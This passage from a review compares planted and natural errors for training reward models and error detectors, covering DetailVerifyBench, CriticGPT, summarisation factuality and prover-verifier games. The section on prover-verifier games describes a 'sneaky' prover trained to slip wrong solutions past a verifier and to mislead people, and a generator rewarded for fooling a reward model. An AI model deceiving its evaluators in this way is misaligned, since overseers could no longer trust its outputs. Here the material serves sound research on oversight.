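A corruptor makes the kinds of error someone asked for, so its mix of errors can differ from the natural one. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes both natural and planted errors for the same 1,000 pictures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro described each picture in about 200 words, and human annotators corrected its mistakes. A second Gemini model then planted errors of ten kinds in the corrected descriptions. It planted 86 errors about the scene and 92 about the camera, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had made 8 and 1 of these. The natural mix also varied with the type of picture. Misread text was the main problem in screenshots and charts, and wrong spatial relations were the main problem in film stills and posters.

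Some natural errors are unlike anything a corruptor would write. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), which studies translation from Sinhala to English, cites Guerreiro and colleagues' argument that synthetic translation errors are fundamentally different from real ones. Real translation systems sometimes repeat a phrase over and over or produce a sentence unrelated to the source.

Natural errors also come in groups. A model that names the wrong composer will probably go on to give the wrong birthplace and dates. *OptArgus* (2026), which had 13 models turn 484 problems into mathematical optimisation models, notes that one output can contain several interacting errors. Corruptors often plant errors one at a time, and *HAD* (2025) lists as a limitation that its detectors look for a single false passage. *ZINA* (2025) plants errors that depend on one another, and reports that their average length and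 frequency are similar to those of real errors. That is an improvement, but planted errors can match real ones on these averages and still have very different content.

An injected error has an exact location, while people often disagree about where a natural one begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov took 154 model outputs in which several annotators had marked the false parts, and compared each annotator's marks with those of the majority of the others. The F1 was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters, but only 0.29 when the marks had to match exactly. A locator trained on a corruptor's exact boundaries therefore learns to mark errors more precisely than human annotators do.

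#### Frequency

Half of the answers in a set of corruption pairs are false, but natural errors can be much rarer. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors trained on injected bugs could exceed 90 percent accuracy on injected test bugs, yet have a precision below 10 percent on real software, meaning that more than nine in ten of their warnings were false. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between real and synthetic bugs.

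The rarity of real bugs could by itself produce a drop of that size. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90 percent of buggy programs and 90 percent of clean ones, and 100 of 10,000 real programs have a bug. It flags 90 buggy programs and 990 clean ones, so its precision is about 8 percent, even if the real bugs look exactly like the injected ones.

A reward model only has to rank answers to the same question, so rare errors harm it less. But in many comparisons both answers or neither will have an error, and the model learns nothing about those cases from corruption pairs.

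#### Confidence

The difference in confidence probably matters most, since a language model tends to assign low probability to planted falsehoods and high probability to its own errors. In the extreme case, a policy always writes the most probable next token, and a reward model that assigns the same probabilities rejects any answer containing a different token. The reward model would catch nearly every planted error and none of the policy's natural ones.

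Natural errors are more varied than planted ones. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) classifies natural hallucinations by their cause inside the model. If the model lacks the fact, its probability spreads over several answers, and repeated attempts will disagree. In other cases, it has learned something false, or it has the right knowledge but a competing association leads it to the wrong item. Uncertainty can help reveal a missing fact, but it is much less useful for detecting a false belief, especially one that the policy and the reward model share.

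### The same models on both kinds of error

Wang and colleagues asked a range of models to mark the false words in the picture descriptions, without training them for the task. The table shows the results for four of them.

| Model | Precision, natural | Recall, natural | Precision, injected | Recall, injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
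| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

These models found injected errors several times as often as natural ones, except for Claude Opus 4.6, which had poor recall on both. The mix of error types can't explain this, because the gap also appears within single types. GPT-5.4 found 70 percent of injected colour errors but 7 percent of natural ones, and 86 percent of injected misread-text errors but 26 percent of natural ones. About 37 percent of the original descriptions had no errors. If these were counted as zeros, they would lower the natural scores, but not by a factor of seven.

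The injected errors were also meant to be hard to detect. GPT-5.2 read each corrupted description without the picture, and the team removed every error it could spot from the text alone. The injector then got feedback on what had given those errors away and tried again. The remaining errors were believable to a reader who couldn't see the picture, but still easy to detect for a model that could.

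The likely reason is that the two kinds of error are selected differently. Gemini 3 Pro made its natural errors when working from the picture, so they are concentrated in details that such models misread. An injector working from a correct description can change any detail, including a large red bus that every model identifies correctly. The same should apply to facts, because a corruptor changes the facts in an answer whether or not models tend to get them wrong.

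These models weren't trained on either kind of error, so the gap measures a difference in difficulty. It doesn't show that training on injected errors fails to help with natural ones.

### Evidence from summarisation

An early example of this problem is FactCC, a 2019 model that checks summaries against news articles. It was trained on rule-based changes and tested on 503 summaries from ten real systems. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect summaries, was 74.1 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

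*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compared training on synthetic errors with training on natural ones. Some of the synthetic errors came from FactCC's rules, which might replace "Norfolk" with "Ohio". Others came from having a model paraphrase a correct summary and taking its tenth-best attempt, on the assumption that it probably contained a mistake. The natural errors came from summaries by real systems, in which people had marked the false words.

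They trained three detectors on each source. The first judges the whole summary. The second judges each grammatical link between two words, such as the link between "arrested" and the person arrested, and learns from labels on those links. The third has the same design as the second but learns only from labels on whole summaries. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy on 500 natural summaries from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

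| Training data | Whole summary | Links, with link labels | Links, without link labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 rule-based examples | 50.9 | 51.2 | 53.6 |
| 40,000 poor paraphrases | 54.2 | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| 2,000 natural summaries | 65.6 | 78.7 | 70.9 |

Detectors trained on tens of thousands of synthetic examples did very well on held-out synthetic errors but hardly better than guessing on natural ones. The same designs scored 11 to 28 points higher when trained with 2,000 natural examples. The detector that learned from labels on individual links gained the most, so the people who marked the errors contributed more than a verdict of right or wrong.

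Goyal and Durrett also examined the errors by hand. On XSum, 60 percent of the errors made by BART, a leading summariser at the time, added information that the article didn't contain, whereas the rules for planting errors mostly swap one item for another.

The result was very different on a second collection, from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where detectors trained on rule-based errors scored 72 to 77 percent on natural summaries, compared with over 90 percent on held-out synthetic ones. The best detector trained on natural XSum errors scored only 55.9 percent. So natural errors from a different source were worse training data than planted errors. The CNN and *Daily Mail* systems mostly made mistakes when shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there.

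The XSum comparison also favours natural errors more than it should, because the 2,000 training summaries and the 500 test summaries came from the same systems and annotators. Training errors seem to help a detector when they resemble the errors it will have to detect. Natural errors often do, but only if they come from a similar model doing a similar task.

The detector trained on natural errors was good enough to improve a policy. Goyal and Durrett used it to find unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries and trained a summariser to ignore them. The average factuality score from human judges rose from 37.4 to 46.5 out of 100, though the test covered only 50 articles.

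A later project, FAVA, got better results from injected errors. In 2024 Abhika Mishra and colleagues had language models insert several types of error into correct passages, then trained a model to find and correct them with the help of retrieved documents. They tested it on about a thousand answers by ChatGPT and Llama 2 in which people had marked the natural errors. FAVA found and classified these errors better than prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its training errors included invented and unverifiable statements as well as swapped names, and the retrieved documents supplied facts that the model lacked. However, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had no training for the task, so we can't tell from this comparison whether FAVA would have learned more from natural errors.

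### OpenAI's critic study

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors on a much larger scale. The team at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to read a question and a program and write comments on the program's faults. The data collection and training had four steps:

1. Contractors edited programs written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review.
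2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. They compared three model-written critiques with their own description. They rated each critique on whether it found the bug, what else it missed, whether it raised trivial or imaginary problems, and how good it was overall.
4. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and PPO trained the critic to earn high scores from it.

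The reward model here scored critiques, not programs. Raters knew what the inserted bug was, so they could check whether a critique mentioned it instead of finding it themselves. They agreed with each other much more when they had this information.

The finished CriticGPT also selected from 28 possible critiques for each program. It chose the one with the highest sum of its reward-model score and a bonus for each problem raised. Increasing the bonus produced longer critiques, which found more bugs but also raised more false alarms.

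#### Results on inserted and natural bugs

The team tested the critic on held-out inserted bugs and on natural ones. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT programs that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault. They were less severe than the inserted bugs. They were also easier for people to find, partly because the sample included only bugs that someone had already found.

On inserted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to those of human contractors more than 80 percent of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but the models caught many more bugs. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 62.8 percent of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7 percent. The standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so CriticGPT's advantage here is smaller but clear.

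Without the search step, CriticGPT did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues say that training on inserted bugs taught it to omit many types of error that were rare among them. On natural bugs, this version could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had received much more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT found more natural bugs and reported fewer false ones.

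The best evidence that planted errors can help with natural ones comes from a test in which McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons for unmodified programs. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 did the evaluation instead of people, and the paper gives no figures for the difference. The team suspects that the critics did worse because raters agreed less without a known bug, which produced a poorer reward model. If so, the planted bugs helped mainly by improving the labels. Ordinary corruption pairs get their labels automatically, so they would not gain in the same way.

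#### False alarms

CriticGPT raised trivial and imaginary problems much more often than human reviewers did, though substantially less often than ChatGPT. The paper plots these rates but gives no numbers, and describes CriticGPT's rate as still quite high. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working alone. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone.

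#### Further tests

The critic was also useful outside programming. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with its critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the rating of supposedly flawless answers as much only 6 percent of the time. The comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged, and because a critique can lead a reviewer to mark down an answer that doesn't deserve it.

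In a test on competitive programming, critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help people choose the correct solution. The team sampled many solutions to hard problems, paired one that passed all the tests with one that failed, and gave people 20 minutes to choose between them. A critic trained on bugs that contractors could invent and explain may be unable to catch the natural errors that remain in solutions to difficult problems.

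The team also trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program, which is close to training a reward model on corruption pairs. This was difficult for small models, which suggests that the bugs left no obvious artefact. On the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54 percent of the time, so a written critique can reveal errors that a single score misses.

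### Newer tests of transfer

The clearest failure is in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, the study of multiplication and sudoku. Its three models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a fifth of their training solutions contained injected errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The team then cut faulty solutions off just after the first error and checked whether the models admitted the mistake. The natural errors came from a copy of the same base model trained only on correct solutions.

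| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, Qwen2.5 on multiplication, the share of errors the model corrected fell from 99 to 40 percent. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original mistake.

At least in multiplication, the kinds of error injected were not the problem. The team sampled 10,000 injected errors for each of 100 natural ones, and 95 to 99 percent of the natural errors appeared word for word among the samples. For Qwen2.5, the injector assigned the exact natural error a probability above 15 percent in 70 of the 100 cases.

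The planted errors occurred at different steps from the natural ones. The injector chose steps at random, so it mostly damaged steps that the model would have done correctly, and the model could detect the errors because the written results differed from its own. Natural errors occur at steps where the model's own result is usually wrong too. The paper attributes the failure to these context-dependent errors. If that is right, a longer list of error types won't fix the problem, because the corruptor also needs information about which facts the policy gets wrong.

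The result may be too pessimistic for reward models. The models in this experiment were tiny and judged mistakes that they were likely to make themselves. A reward model built from a larger or different model would share fewer of the policy's mistakes, and if it had a document to consult, it could correct some of the mistakes it did share.

Two other experiments found better transfer. In *HalluGen* (2025), a small network learned from synthetic examples alone to detect false details in restored images. Its AUROC was 0.91 for planted details that contradicted the original measurement, 0.77 for those consistent with it, and 0.73 on the real outputs of restoration systems. If most real errors are of the harder, consistent type, the drop is small (from 0.77 to 0.73), but restored images are very different from factual answers.

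*HalluPeer* (2026) is closer. It trained detectors on errors that a Qwen model had planted in reviews of scientific papers. When other language models planted the test errors, F1 on the basic detection task changed by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the detectors weren't relying much on patterns specific to Qwen's errors. The team then searched 1,161 real reviews from another conference by hand and found 20 genuine errors. The largest detector caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 22.1 percent of the rest.

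The detector caught all 20 errors, but with so few, its true recall could be as low as about 83 percent. The false alarms are a bigger problem. If each error was in a separate review, the detector flagged about 272 reviews, of which 252 were fine. A person looking for errors could still skip more than three-quarters of the reviews, but using the detector as a reward would penalize many correct texts.

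Neither experiment trained the same detector on natural errors for comparison, and studies that do so seem to be rare. Goyal and Durrett's study is still the closest to a fair test. Comparisons on injected errors don't show which training better prepares a model for natural errors, because they favour training on injected ones. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) found that models trained on real bugs did worse on synthetic bugs than models trained on synthetic bugs. In Pandit and colleagues' study, training on natural errors did worse than training on deliberate ones, also on a test of injected errors.

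### Three alternatives

#### Sampling real mistakes and checking them

The direct alternative is to collect wrong answers that the policy itself produces. *TrueTeacher* (2023) does this for summaries. Models of several sizes summarise articles, a large language model labels each summary as consistent with its article or not, and a classifier trains on the labels. Real outputs can include rare errors that nobody would think to plant.

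The main expense is checking the answers. Wang and colleagues paid 17 yuan for each picture description with errors and 12 for each one without, or about 15,000 yuan (a little over $2,000) for 1,000 descriptions. Anyone with good eyesight can do that job, but checking medical or legal answers takes expensive specialists, and CriticGPT's human reviewers needed 50 minutes for a single program. Using a language model as the judge is much cheaper, but it will approve falsehoods it has learned as fact, and those are the ones the reward model most needs to learn to reject.

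Sampled answers also bring back the differences in length and style that corruption was meant to remove. The annotators in *DetailVerifyBench* solved this well by correcting each false detail and otherwise keeping the original sentences and vocabulary. The resulting pair differs only in its facts, like a good corruption pair, but its error is one that a model really made. The signs of editing are now in the *correct* text, so a developer would have to check for artefacts there.

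Combining planted and natural errors can keep the cost down. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* trains detectors first on injected bugs, to teach the general task, and then on real ones. The resulting detectors performed well on real bugs of three types and on current open-source software. The same order should work for a reward model, which would train on a large set of corruption pairs and then on a few thousand checked natural errors. The natural errors need replacing from time to time, because a policy's mistakes change as it trains.

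#### Ranking one wrong answer above another

A developer may have no correct answer to a hard question. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Jihan Yao and colleagues, ICLR 2025) trains on pairs in which both answers are wrong but one is closer to the truth. If nobody knew when the Eiffel Tower opened, a judge might still be able to tell that 1887 is a better guess than 1950.

The team got the rankings from language models by asking them to judge the answers, by using the probabilities they gave the answers, or by counting how often they repeated an answer. Across seven models and eight datasets, the rankings were up to 20.9 percent better than random guessing. Models trained on the rankings gave wrong answers that were less wrong, and sometimes gave right ones.

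Even the best of these labels are far from reliable. They also require some answers to be more wrong than others. That works for dates and quantities, but it is hard to say whether naming the wrong composer is worse than naming the wrong symphony. A reward model trained only on wrong answers also never learns to rank a correct answer above a nearly correct one, which is what corruption pairs are useful for.

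#### Training a model to write convincing wrong answers

A corruptor that follows a fixed prompt doesn't get better at deceiving the reward model, but one trained in a prover-verifier game does. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published the main experiment with language models in 2024, using grade-school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in two roles. It earned a reward when the verifier accepted its correct solutions as a "helpful" prover or its incorrect ones as a "sneaky" prover. The team then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

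Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. This second change is worrying because it means the method also produces a model that is skilled at deceiving people. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to get the right answer.

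Di and colleagues use a simpler version with a single round. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to prefer correct mathematical solutions, then trained a generator with this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r q + \lambda_c c & \text{if the answer is wrong and the format is right} \\ \lambda_c c & \text{if the answer is right and the format is right} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is broken.} \end{cases}$$

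Here $q$ is the reward model's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $c$ is a language model's rating of the reasoning, and $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$ are weights. The generator gets the highest reward by writing a solution that looks right but reaches the wrong answer. The penalty for broken format stops it from being wrong trivially, for example by leaving out the answer.

The team used these solutions as the worse answers in DPO and the policy's own correct solutions as the better ones. All the policies had already been trained with reinforcement learning (RL). As a control, the team used ordinary wrong solutions obtained by repeated sampling. The table gives the average of seven benchmark scores, recalculated because the paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

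| Policy | RL only | DPO, ordinary wrong solutions | DPO, convincing wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Convincing wrong solutions did better than ordinary ones for every policy, which is evidence against the view that natural errors are always the best training data. But the gain over the starting policies is only 0.3 to 0.6 points, well short of the 2.03 percent in the abstract. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain depends on ARC, a set of school science questions, and without ARC the average falls slightly. The policies trained on ordinary wrong solutions may also have done poorly partly because some stopped giving answers in the expected form. Two of them scored 21.2 percent on GPQA, a four-option science test where guessing gives 25 percent.

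A language model classified most of the generator's errors as false facts or theorems within coherent reasoning, and most of the errors in ordinary wrong solutions as faulty logic. The generator's errors might suit training a reward model for factual answers, but the experiment covered only mathematics and trained only policies, not reward models.

Another test shows how much the method depends on knowing the right answer. When the team dropped the requirement that the generator's answers be wrong, some of the supposedly bad solutions could be correct. Training on these with DPO lowered the untrained 7-billion-parameter policy's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 27.0, whereas the full method raised it to 34.5. Mathematics has answer keys to check against, but on open factual questions, a generator rewarded for fooling a judge could earn its reward by writing something true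 that the judge wrongly marks as false.

### When corruption keeps an advantage

Corruption is most useful when nobody can check a new answer but a trustworthy old one exists. For example, a specialist has already checked a passage in a pharmacology textbook, so changing its dose from 5 milligrams to 50 produces a false statement without further expert work. If a policy writes a new answer about the same drug, someone has to verify every claim in it. All three alternatives do worse here because they need a way to tell which sampled or generated answers are wrong, or at least worse.

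Planting errors also helps when natural ones are rare. At the rate found in the real peer reviews, collecting 1,000 natural errors would mean reading about 58,000 reviews. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives this as one reason for using planted errors in its test of detectors. Its other reasons are that annotation is expensive and that natural errors are unpredictable and vary between models. A corruptor can also produce new test items whenever the old ones may have leaked into training data.

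Planted errors let a developer train against mistakes that are too dangerous to wait for, such as tenfold dosage errors, before any policy has made one in public.

A corruptor could imitate natural errors more closely if it targeted claims the policy gets wrong. The developer would ask the policy each question several times, find the claims on which its answers disagree with the trusted text, and have the corruptor insert the policy's wrong version into the correct answer. The two answers in each pair would still match in style, and the error would be where the policy makes one. This method requires a reference for each question, but nobody has to check each sample if a program or language model can compare short claims reliably. None of the experiments above tests this combination on a reward model.
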